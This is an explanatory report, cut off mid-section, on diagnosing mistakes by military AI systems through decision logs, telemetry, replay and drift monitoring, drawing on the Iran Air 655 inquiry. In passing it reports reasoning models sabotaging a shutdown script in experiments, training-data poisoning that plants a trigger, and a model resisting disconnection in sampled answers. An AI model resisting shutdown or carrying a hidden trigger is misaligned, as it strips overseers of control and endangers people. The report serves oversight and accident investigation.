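# Monitoring, audit logging and explainability for diagnosing the behavior of military AI systems

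## What has to be told apart when a military AI system makes a mistake?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to recognize objects in images, to rank possible targets for a commander and, in some weapons, to select and attack targets without further human input. All of these systems make mistakes, and finding out why is a form of accident investigation. The evidence comes from decision logs (time-stamped records of what a system received, what it produced, which version ran and what people did with the output), telemetry (measurements that a fielded system sends or stores about its inputs, state and performance), statistics on past outcomes, and explanation methods that try to show which features of an input produced an output. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

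### One wrong label, nine possible causes

In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone films a road at dusk. Its image classifier, a program that assigns each object in a picture to a category, labels a truck full of irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.91. An officer accepts the label, and a strike destroys the truck. A patrol finds the pipes two days later.

The patrol has supplied the ground truth, meaning the facts against which one judges an output. It has not supplied the cause, and at least nine would fit:

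- Chance error: any classifier with an error rate above zero will miss now and then.
- Poor sensor data: dust on the lens blurred the pipes into launch tubes.
- Enemy decoys or jamming: the enemy dressed up the truck to draw fire, or jammed the data link so that half the frames never arrived.
- Operator error: the officer loaded the settings for a different region.
- A software fault: the program attached one vehicle's label to the picture of its neighbor.
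- Drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers: planting season began, and pipe trucks now fill a road that had none when the developers gathered their training images.
- Poisoned training data: someone tampered with those images so that a painted stripe produces the label "launcher".
- A badly specified objective: the developers' scoring rule punished missed launchers heavily and false alarms hardly at all, so the classifier calls every doubtful vehicle a launcher.
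- A misaligned objective: the scoring rule was sound, but launchers in the training images always stood beside earthworks, and the classifier learned to find earthworks.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, lists causes of failure in its definition of the term. It defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists are human error, poor interaction between people and machines, breakdowns, coding errors, degraded communications, enemy action and unforeseen battlefield situations. Enemy action includes cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

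The directive's list of causes of failure does not include a misaligned objective. The list is open ("including, but not limited to"), so it doesn't exclude one, and a classifier that looks for earthworks does fail to perform as intended. Still, an investigator who works through the named causes will examine people, hardware, code, the enemy and the surroundings, and may never ask what objective the system learned. The November 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists excerpted when it came out, already opened with nearly the same causes. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive, so the wording may change.

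### Systematic deviation and noise

Sorting the causes of a military AI system's errors begins with examining many errors together, because one strike is not enough to tell whether the errors share a direction. Noise is error that varies from case to case without a stable direction. A systematic deviation is an error that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, whatever its cause.

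Statisticians separate the two with the bias-variance decomposition. Suppose a system estimates how far east of a reference point a vehicle stands. Write $f$ for the true distance, $\hat{y}$ for the system's estimate, and $y = f + \varepsilon$ for the distance that surveyors later record. Their measuring error $\varepsilon$ averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$ and does not depend on the estimate. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many passes under the same conditions, the expected squared error is

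$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{y})^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]-f\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}-\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{irreducible error}}$$

Squared bias measures how far the system's average answer lies from the truth. Variance measures how widely single answers scatter around that average. Irreducible error is the scatter in the recorded truth, which no improvement to the system can remove. The formula follows from writing $y-\hat{y}$ as $(f-\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]) + (\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}]-\hat{y}) + \varepsilon$ and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because the last two parts each average zero and are independent.

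Suppose a system's location estimates average 12 meters too far east and scatter with a standard deviation of 5 meters, while the surveyors' error has a standard deviation of 3 meters. The expected squared error is 144 + 25 + 9 = 178 square meters, and bias accounts for 81 percent of it. A second system's estimates average only 2 meters too far east but scatter with a standard deviation of 12 meters, so its expected squared error is 4 + 144 + 9 = 157 square meters. The totals are close, but the two systems need different repairs. Moving every estimate 12 meters west would remove the first system's bias but make the second system worse. Averaging several independent estimates would reduce the second system's scatter but would not reduce the first system's bias.

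Whether an error counts as chance or systematic depends on which cases are treated as occurring "under the same conditions". An ordinary image classifier gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so scatter appears only across images, and someone has to decide which images belong together. Suppose the drone's classifier mislabels 10 vehicles in 1,000. Across the whole set, that looks like chance error at a rate of 1 percent. But if all ten are among the twelve pipe trucks that crossed the road at dusk, the deviation is systematic, and investigators will miss it unless they sort the images by cargo and light.

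Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the same kind of split to language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. They usually gave a fixed model the same task at least 30 times and measured what fraction of its error came from variance. That fraction rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, on both science questions and software repair. Larger models were steadier on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the variance share held level or grew. Hägele and colleagues liken variance-dominated failures to industrial accidents and equate bias-dominated ones with misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective.

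The second equation oversimplifies, especially in war. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times may just be wrong about the chemistry. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective and the gap between that objective and the one people intended. They believed the latter gap played no meaningful part in their tasks. Benchmarks also have no enemy, and on a battlefield decoys and changes of season produce further bias.

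### Detecting a pattern, then attributing it

So showing that an error is systematic does not show that it is misalignment. Drift pushes errors in one direction. So does a decoy that works, and so does an alarm threshold that someone set too low. Diagnosis has two steps: detecting a pattern, and then attributing the pattern to a cause. Evidence that settles the first can be worth nothing for the second, as Bayes' rule makes plain. For a misaligned objective $M$, drift $D$ and some evidence $E$,

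$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(D\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid D)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(D)}$$

If both causes are equally likely to produce mislabeled pipe trucks at dusk, the likelihood ratio is one, and even a hundred such errors don't change the odds between the causes. The odds change only with an observation that is more likely under one cause than the other. For example, if drift is the cause, there should have been few errors before planting season, whereas a classifier that looks for earthworks should have gone wrong in winter too. Replay, which means running the logged inputs through the same version of the system again, can provide other observations that help distinguish the causes.

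Research on language models shows how a real, repeated behavior can be attributed to the wrong cause. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script instead, which at face value looks like self-preservation. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, most of the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the likelier cause was an ambiguous instruction, and military orders can be ambiguous too.

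Erratic behavior does not rule out misalignment either. Graham and colleagues put 175 short, clear questions to a range of models, 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. Ordinary commercial models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A model given extra training on insecure code, a standard laboratory method for producing misbehavior, averaged about 2.4, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. The two least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so lost ability may explain part of their inconsistency. Graham and colleagues also dispute the trend with model size that Hägele and colleagues reported. They write that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data. The share of variance therefore does not identify a cause, whether it is high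 or low.

Investigators have to identify the cause of a mistake from the traces it leaves. The traces in the table follow from how each cause works in a system like the drone's classifier. "Explanations" here means a display of the image regions that most influenced a label. The traces will be less clear in real cases, especially when two causes act together.

| Cause | Decision log | Telemetry | Outcomes | Explanations | Most easily confused with |
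|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance error | Normal inputs, correct version | Normal | Misses scatter across objects, places and times | No common feature from one miss to the next | Drift in its early days |
| Poor sensor data | Blurred, cropped or missing frames | Sensor warnings, weak signal | Errors cluster on one sensor or in one kind of weather | Influence falls on blur or glare | Jamming |
| Enemy decoys or jamming | Decoys: clean images of a false object. Jamming: gaps and lost position fixes | Decoys: normal. Jamming: interference on several units at once | Errors cluster where the enemy gains from them | Decoys: the right features on the wrong object | Drift (decoys); poor sensor data (jamming) |
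| Operator error | Wrong settings, a dismissed warning, or a correct output and a wrong action | Normal | Errors follow a person, a shift or a screen layout | Sensible for the settings in use | Software fault in the display |
| Software fault | Onset coincides with a new version; stored output and displayed output may differ | Error codes, timing faults | Sudden start on every unit with that version | Often normal, because the fault lies before or after the model | Poisoned training data, which also arrives with a new version |
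| Drift | Inputs differ from those in testing | Input statistics move; scores may or may not fall | Error rate rises with time or after a move to new terrain | Influence falls on features that used to separate the categories | Enemy decoys |
| Poisoned training data | Clean inputs that share an odd mark | Normal | Good performance except where the mark appears | Influence falls on the mark, if the method catches it | Misaligned objective |
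| Badly specified objective | Output obeys the written rule or threshold | Normal | Errors from the first day, wherever the rule and the intention part | Influence falls on features that the rule favors | Misaligned objective |
| Misaligned objective | Clean inputs, correct version, sound specification, wrong output | Normal | Errors lean one way across changed circumstances | Influence may fall on features irrelevant to the task | Badly specified objective |

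A system is misaligned when the objective it actually pursues differs from what its designers and commanders intended. A bad specification can cause this, as when a classifier learns the wrong objective from a lopsided scoring rule. Other specification faults, such as a list of protected sites that omits a clinic, don't change the objective. A reviewer can find either kind of fault by reading the scoring rule or the site list. If those documents are sound and the behavior is still wrong, the reviewer can only examine the trained system itself, and most of the evidence the table lists for this kind of fault is the absence of other causes.

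### The kinds of system at issue

Image classifiers are the simplest case. They map a picture to a label, and their "objective" is little more than the pattern they learned to match.

Under the Department of Defense's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone has switched it on. Any human error with such a system has to come earlier, in the choice of place, time and settings. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that software then appears to have picked the exact object, probably propane tanks. Investigators inferred this from an Nvidia computer and software in the wreckage. Such evidence can show that a machine made the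 last choice, but it is much less useful for judging whether that choice was an error, since the operators may have wanted the tanks hit.

Decision-support systems propose or rank targets and a person decides, so every outcome depends on both the software's output and that person's judgment. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal program of record in March 2026, is intelligence and targeting software. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include such software once it can select and engage targets by itself.

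Language-model agents use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. Agents are the hardest of the four to diagnose because the same input can produce different outputs, their chains of action are long, and instructions in ordinary language can have the kind of ambiguity that led to the shutdown results.

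### Why a commander needs the diagnosis

After the classifier mistakes the pipe truck for a launcher, a commander has to decide whether to keep it running. Stopping it also carries a risk, because real launchers may go unseen. The Department of Defense accepts this trade-off. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as never engaging.

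The right response depends on the cause. A dirty lens needs cleaning, and the drone can fly again the next day. If decoys fooled the system, it needs a second kind of sensor. If the cause is drift, a commander can bar strikes on trucks at dusk until the developers retrain the model. Poisoned data or a misaligned objective is a reason to withdraw every copy of that version, because they all have the same fault and nobody yet knows under what other conditions it will appear.

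Systematic errors also undermine the usual safeguard of a second check. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 2 percent of trucks. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same truck in 0.04 percent of cases. If both learned the same bias from the same images, they can mislabel the same 2 percent, and the second check adds nothing. Human checks may also become less common. NDTV reports that the US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official insisted that a person remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

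NSPM-11 puts more of this decision on the military. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A company that suspected a misaligned objective in its own fielded model could warn the Pentagon but could not switch the model off on its own.

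## What can a decision log establish after an engagement?

On July 3, 1988, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. The US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz at the time. Seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter diving to attack. Investigators could compare the memories of the people involved with a detailed machine recording, which few wartime investigations have.

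### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers that track aircraft and control missiles. Some critics suspected a malfunction. In mid-July it was still unclear whether the electronics had given the crew wrong information or the crew had misread correct information, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first told the public that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the paper's *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

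Magnetic tapes on the ship stored data from the radar and from the computers that ran the consoles and weapons. A courier took them to a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts reconstructed the aircraft's path second by second and identified many of the buttons that operators had pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared this record with what the crew had reported.

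| | The ship's report later that day | The Aegis tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet at missile launch and climbing; 13,500 feet when the first missile struck |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots at launch |
| Identification codes | Mode II-1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and Mode III-6675 | Mode III-6760 only |

The codes are an aircraft's automatic replies to a radio query. Military aircraft use Mode II, while any aircraft can use Mode III.

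The tapes held two separate measurements of altitude, one from the ship's radar and one transmitted by the airliner's transponder. Both rose steadily until the missile struck. A radar fault was unlikely to produce readings that matched the transponder's, and sailors on the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, also remembered the airliner climbing. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, which shifted the diagnosis from the machine to the people using it. He added that the captain might not have fired had he relied on the computer's data alone.

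The time stamps also explained some of the wrong beliefs. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The F-14 code probably came from another aircraft. An identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but the listening window of his query equipment did not follow a selected aircraft, so for almost 90 seconds it kept listening for replies from the airfield. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

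That explanation leaves some of the fault with the equipment. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into making the window follow the selected aircraft and adding altitude to the large screens that senior officers watched. Time's headline after his findings leaked, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, separated human error from equipment failure more sharply than the evidence supports, since Aegis had measured correctly but its displays had made a mistake easy.

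The tapes did not show why the crew believed the aircraft was descending. In the last half minute, a petty officer called out falling altitudes, although his console should have shown a climb. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused range with altitude. A psychiatrist and a physiologist sent by the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that under stress he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Three others on watch supported his belief, but nobody could tell whether they had reached it independently. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe conceded that the inquiry had not reconciled the reports of descent with the data.

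The record also had gaps. Analysts could not extract data from the display system, so the console actions of the captain, his air-defense adviser and the tactical action officer remained unknown. No other ship had tapes, and Fogarty never obtained the airliner's flight recorder.

A later Navy history, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, puts some of the blame back on the software. According to this account, Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides was using, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. This fits an entry in the 1988 timeline, which shows that an operator briefly selected track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. None of the opinions released in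 1988 mentions the reused number. The account explains the answer the captain received better than it explains the petty officer's repeated calls. The captain asked his question aloud, so no console data could confirm which number he used.

### What the log has to contain

Aegis followed rules that engineers had written, so a record of its inputs and displays explained much of its behavior. A classifier's log needs to record more, because the classifier's behavior depends on millions of numbers set during training, and two versions can label the same picture differently. The table shows how each log entry applies to the pipe truck that the drone's classifier labeled a rocket launcher.

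| Entry | What it contains | What it can settle about the pipe truck |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The frames as the model received them, or their hashes with the frames stored elsewhere | Whether the picture was blurred, incomplete or clean |
| Version and configuration | Exact model file, surrounding software, thresholds, regional settings, any random seed | Whether the officer loaded the wrong region, or the errors began with an update |
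| Output and confidence | "Launcher", 0.91 | Whether the score cleared the alarm threshold |
| Alternatives | The other labels and their scores | Whether "truck" was a close second or barely registered |
| Operator's view and actions | What the screen displayed, for how long, and every key pressed | Whether the officer saw the same label that the model produced |
| Synchronized time | One clock for sensor, model, screen and weapon | Whether the officer approved before or after a corrected label arrived |

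The first entry can be stored as full video or as hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and nobody can rebuild the data from it. If the drone streams video at 8 megabits per second for 20 hours, the video takes up 72 gigabytes. One 32-byte hash per frame, at 30 frames per second, takes up about 69 megabytes, roughly a thousandth as much. The hashes can prove that a stored frame is the one the model received, but if nobody kept the frame, they can't help investigators work out why the model misread it. A reasonable compromise is to hash every frame and keep the full video from several minutes before each engagement until several minutes after it.

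A classifier's confidence score of 0.91 means a 91 percent chance of being right only if testers have confirmed that such scores match actual success rates, and even then the match may not hold on new terrain. The scores for alternative labels are often more useful. If "launcher" scored 0.91 in the strike frame and "truck" scored 0.88 a second earlier, the label was unstable, and the officer should have seen that.

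The Vincennes inquiry shows the value of the last two rows. Fogarty had no record of the captain's console, so he had to rely on testimony for what the captain looked at. Investigators could place the 7,800-foot reading after the missile's impact only because the records shared a common clock. Even a small clock error can reverse the apparent order of events. If the model's clock runs two seconds ahead of the screen's, a warning that appeared one second before the officer pressed "approve" will seem to have appeared one second after.

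The log for a language model must be longer: it needs the full text of the model's instructions, any documents the model retrieved, its sampling settings, and, for an agent, each tool it called and each reply it received. A summary of the instructions is not enough, because a change in wording can change the answer.

### Making tampering visible

A log is poor evidence if someone could have edited it after the strike. Paperwork protected the Vincennes tapes only from July 5, two days after the shootdown, when the courier collected them. The laboratory signed a receipt for them the next day. For the two days the tapes were still on board, investigators had to rely on the crew's good faith.

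A hash chain can extend the protection back to the moment of recording. It relies on a function $H$ that turns any data into a fixed-length hash. The same data always give the same hash, the smallest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody has a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. If $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $h_0$ an agreed starting value and $\|$ means "followed by", then

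$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i).$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. The recorder starts from $h_0$ when the mission begins.
2. For each new record, it attaches the previous hash, computes a new hash from the two together and stores it beside the record.
3. At short intervals it sends the latest hash to a place the unit does not control, such as a server at another headquarters.
4. After an incident, investigators recompute the chain from the beginning and compare the results with the hashes that left the unit at the time.

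Suppose a mission produces 1,000 records, and somebody later edits record 412 so that the classifier's score reads 0.61 instead of 0.91. The stored hash of record 412 no longer matches the record. If the forger recomputes that hash, the hash of record 413 no longer matches, and so on to the last record. A computer can recompute all 589 hashes in well under a second, which is why the third step matters. If the recorder sent out the hash of record 500 during the mission, that hash won't match the one in the forged chain.

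Someone who captures a drone can rewrite or delete undetected only the log entries made since the drone last transmitted a hash. If it sends a hash every ten seconds, at most ten seconds of entries are exposed. If jamming blocks transmission, the exposed period grows until the link returns.

A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when the recorder made it. If the enemy feeds the drone a false position, the chain will preserve the false position. And it can't reveal an event that the software never passed to the recorder, unless the log has some other trace of it, such as a missile launch with no target approval recorded before it.

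### Replay

In 1988 the Navy used an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island, Virginia, to reconstruct part of the shootdown for Crowe and the secretary of defense. When software makes the decision, investigators can replay the decision itself. They load the version named in the log, restore its settings, feed in the logged input and compare the new output with the original.

An assistant built on a language model might read intelligence reports and recommend which site to examine next. The model usually draws each word at random from a set of likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same reports. In one hypothetical incident, it recommends a clinic after wrongly identifying it as a weapons depot. Investigators rerun a saved, unchanged copy of the model 20 times on the logged reports, and it repeats the error in 19 runs. In a second incident, involving different reports, the error recurs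 in only 2 of 20 runs.

Counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, with $p$ for the share of wrong answers, splits the expected squared error into squared bias and variance:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p).$$

Variance makes up 5 percent of the error for the first incident, where $p = 0.95$, and 90 percent for the second, where $p = 0.10$. Hägele and colleagues used the same split to score the tests that a coding agent's program passed or failed.

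In the first incident, something in the reports, the instructions or the model reliably produces the wrong recommendation, and a commander should expect it again whenever similar reports arrive. The investigators still don't know whether the cause is an ambiguous order, a forged report or a misaligned objective, but they can look for the cause by changing one element at a time. If the error vanishes when they remove one informant's message, they can examine that message next.

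The second result suggests that the error came from random variation between runs, but the assistant is still unreliable. An assistant that mistakes a clinic for a depot in one run out of ten would, on average, do so five times in 50 similar cases. Running it several times and comparing the answers may fix this, whereas in the first incident more runs would mostly repeat the mistake.

Twenty runs leave a wide margin of uncertainty. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate is 75 to 99.9 percent in the first incident and 1 to 32 percent in the second. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference is real, but investigators could conclude much less from 9 failures in 20. They should also leave the original mistake out of the count, because they chose the case for that mistake and including it would inflate the failure rate.

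The drone's classifier needs a different test, because 20 exact reruns would all give the same label without showing how close that label was to changing. One exact rerun is still useful, because if the frozen classifier labels the logged frame "truck" when the officer saw the label "launcher", the fault probably lies outside the model, perhaps in the display software, a damaged memory chip or a wrong version number in the log.

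To learn how stable the label is, investigators have to rerun the classifier on slightly altered versions of the picture. They can shift the crop by a few pixels, change the brightness by 2 percent or use neighboring frames from the same video. If 19 of 20 altered pictures are still labeled "launcher", the classifier's mistake about this truck is stable. If only 2 are, the original frame was close to the boundary between two labels, and a little more dust or light would have changed the result. Investigators should set the size of the changes in advance, because strong enough distortion will change almost any label.

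Larger, deliberate changes to a frame can test particular causes. If investigators suspect that the classifier relies on earthworks beside the road, they can edit out the earthworks and leave the truck unchanged. Suppose they judge that the label would then change to "truck" with probability 0.9 if their suspicion is right and 0.1 if the cause is drift. Seeing it change multiplies the odds of their suspicion over drift by nine. Further altered copies of the same frame don't each multiply the odds by nine again, because they aren't independent evidence. For that, investigators need frames of other trucks and other roads, ideally including some from before planting season.

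None of this works if the model version or the input is missing. A newer version of the classifier may label the truck correctly because the developers fixed the fault or because an unrelated change moved the decision boundary, and neither result shows why the earlier version failed. The risk of losing a version is especially high for models that run on a vendor's servers, since the vendor may withdraw it before anyone learns that it made a mistake. A military buyer would have to require by contract that the vendor keep every fielded version. If the input is missing, investigators can build a similar scene, but they can't know whether it contains whatever misled the model.

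Agents further complicate reruns because their actions change what they see next. Investigators can give the agent the tool replies recorded in the log, but once it takes a different action, those replies no longer fit. Investigators then need a simulator to generate new ones, so the rest of the rerun tests the agent in a simulated world.

### How much language models vary from run to run

The test on the clinic recommendations assumes that language models' responses vary enough for the count to be informative. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) made an early measurement of this variation in a military setting, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Each model wrote advice to the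 US president in its own words, rather than choosing from a menu of actions as in earlier studies. They ran 20 simulations per model, and in each one they drew 20 responses to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs.

Shrivastava and colleagues measure inconsistency as one minus BERTScore. BERTScore rates how similar two texts are by representing each word as numbers that reflect its meaning in context and matching it with the closest word in the other text. Identical texts therefore have an inconsistency score of 0, and unrelated ones typically score about 1. To calibrate the measure, they altered answers to general questions in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the text 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

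Each of the five models gave responses that varied in meaning. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Responses varied less after a US ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties than at the start of the crisis, whether China called for calm or pressed its claims.

Shrivastava and colleagues also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, rewording could produce more inconsistency than random sampling had. An investigator who replays a decision by retyping the order from memory may therefore introduce more variation than the model's own randomness would.

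The study did not measure error, because a diplomatic crisis has no single correct answer and two sensible advisers can recommend different things. The models it tested are generations behind those in use today, so the scores are of historical interest. The method applies better to newer models. It consists of repeating the exact prompt, comparing every pair of answers and calibrating the score on texts whose differences are known.

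Hägele and colleagues used tasks with right answers, so they could measure bias as well as variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. For coding, they ran every model 30 times on 500 software repairs. For the multiple-choice questions, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each, 30 in all. The variance on these questions therefore combines the effects of random word choice and changes in the prompt, which an investigator replaying a single incident would want to separate.

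One of their comparisons split the runs for each question into those longer than the median and those shorter. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer runs. Since the question was the same, its difficulty can't explain the gap. If a logged mistake came at the end of an unusually long chain of reasoning, the reruns should include chains of similar length, because short ones may understate how much the model varies.

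Hägele and colleagues also measured the effect of averaging. They took 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of hard science problems and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. This supports repeated runs as a remedy for the second clinic incident but not for the first. They point out that averaging is rarely practical for agents acting in the world, where nobody can reset the situation and try again. A missile launch, to take an extreme case, cannot be undone.

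In one set of transcripts, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. A log of a real incident would contain only one of those answers. If the model resisted disconnection in that answer, an investigator who had no reruns to compare it with could mistake one sampled response for a settled aim.

How much a model's answers vary between runs depends heavily on the task. Ordinary commercial models were almost perfectly consistent on the short, clear questions that Graham and colleagues repeated, but advice in an open-ended crisis is much less constrained. A published average therefore cannot replace rerunning the same model on the same input.

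### Flight recorders for robots and weapons

Aviation dealt with part of this problem by making recorders standard equipment, and in 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed doing the same for robots with an "ethical black box". *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes it as a device, built to survive an accident, that continuously records a robot's sensor inputs, actuator outputs and relevant internal states, along with the date and time. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) extends the idea to AI systems in general and adds the operator's behavior, the effects of each action and the location. In a self-driving car, for instance, the box would record both the driver and the automation.

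Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard so that investigators could read records from different makers' robots. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, then rehearsed an inquiry. Volunteers acted out an accident in which one of them wore a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, and compared their testimony with the recorder's data, much as Fogarty had done with the Aegis tapes. A staged accident with willing witnesses is a reasonable test of the procedure, but it provides little evidence of how an inquiry would work when witnesses may face punishment and the enemy holds the wreckage.

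These designs are for robots that work among people, and a weapon's recorder would need to keep some data for longer. Recorders overwrite their oldest data to save space. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. On the Vincennes, 30 seconds would have covered the last reports that the aircraft was descending but not the false F-14 code, which appeared about four minutes before the ship launched its missiles. Even 25 hours would have been too short in the pipe truck case, because the patrol found the pipes two days after the strike. A weapon's recorder should therefore automatically lock the data around every engagement, before anyone knows whether the engagement was a mistake.

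A weapon that destroys itself on impact is likely to destroy its recorder too. The weapon would have to transmit its record before impact, but a radio transmission can reveal its position or fail under jamming. A drone that returns could keep the whole record on board, but the data would need encryption in case the enemy captured the drone. Units at war can also leave recorders switched off or lose them.

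### Events and reasons

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that if an ethical black box recorded the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident, an investigator could discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This contradicts the usual objection to such recorders, which is that they capture events but not reasons.

Whether that is right depends on how the robot works. The claim is about an "ethical governor", a component that checks proposed actions against ethical constraints. Suppose its log shows that it permitted option A because the predicted harm was 0.2 and the limit was 0.3. If the actual harm was 0.8, the investigator can see that the faulty step was the harm prediction, and the logged steps are the robot's reasons in the only sense the investigator needs. The drone's classifier has no such steps. A recorder could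 save every number the classifier computed in reaching the label "launcher", but nobody could read those numbers as a reason. A language model can write out reasoning before it answers, but that text may not reveal what drove the answer.

The Vincennes inquiry ran into the same limit with people. Investigators could establish from the tapes what the petty officer's console should have shown while he was reporting that the aircraft was descending. The tapes could not show why he reported this, so the Navy consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who gave an informed opinion.

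The objection is weaker when investigators have the frozen version as well as the log, because they can create new events by running it on edited images. If removing the earthworks changes the label from "launcher" to "truck" in images of many different roads, they have shown that the label depends on earthworks, without examining the model's internals. A human witness can't relive the same seven minutes 20 times with one detail changed. This experiment can't show whether the dependence came from the developers' scoring rule or from the training images, and a recorder on the drone would contain neither.

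## Can monitoring of inputs and telemetry show that a system has drifted?

Investigators usually read a decision log after something has gone wrong, whereas a monitor checks the same kinds of data while the system is in use and raises an alarm when they stop resembling data from an earlier period. Usually no ground truth is available at that point. The patrol found the irrigation pipes two days after the strike, and many targets never get a visit. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem in banking, where the correct answers for fraud and credit decisions arrive weeks to months later. It argues that statistical substitutes can be used in the meantime but miss some problems. In the US military, fewer people now collect ground truth. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that US Central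 Command's team for assessing civilian casualties had shrunk from ten people to one.

### Three kinds of change

Write $X$ for an input, such as a picture of a vehicle, and $Y$ for the right answer. One can factor the probability of seeing them together by starting from either one:

$$P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(X,Y) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a monitoring toolkit funded by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, uses these factors to separate three kinds of drift.

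Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. DataEval's example is a vehicle detector that was trained on clear daytime pictures and now works in heavy fog. A truck in fog should still be labeled a truck, but few training pictures looked like the foggy ones. It is also covariate shift when pipe trucks fill the road in planting season.

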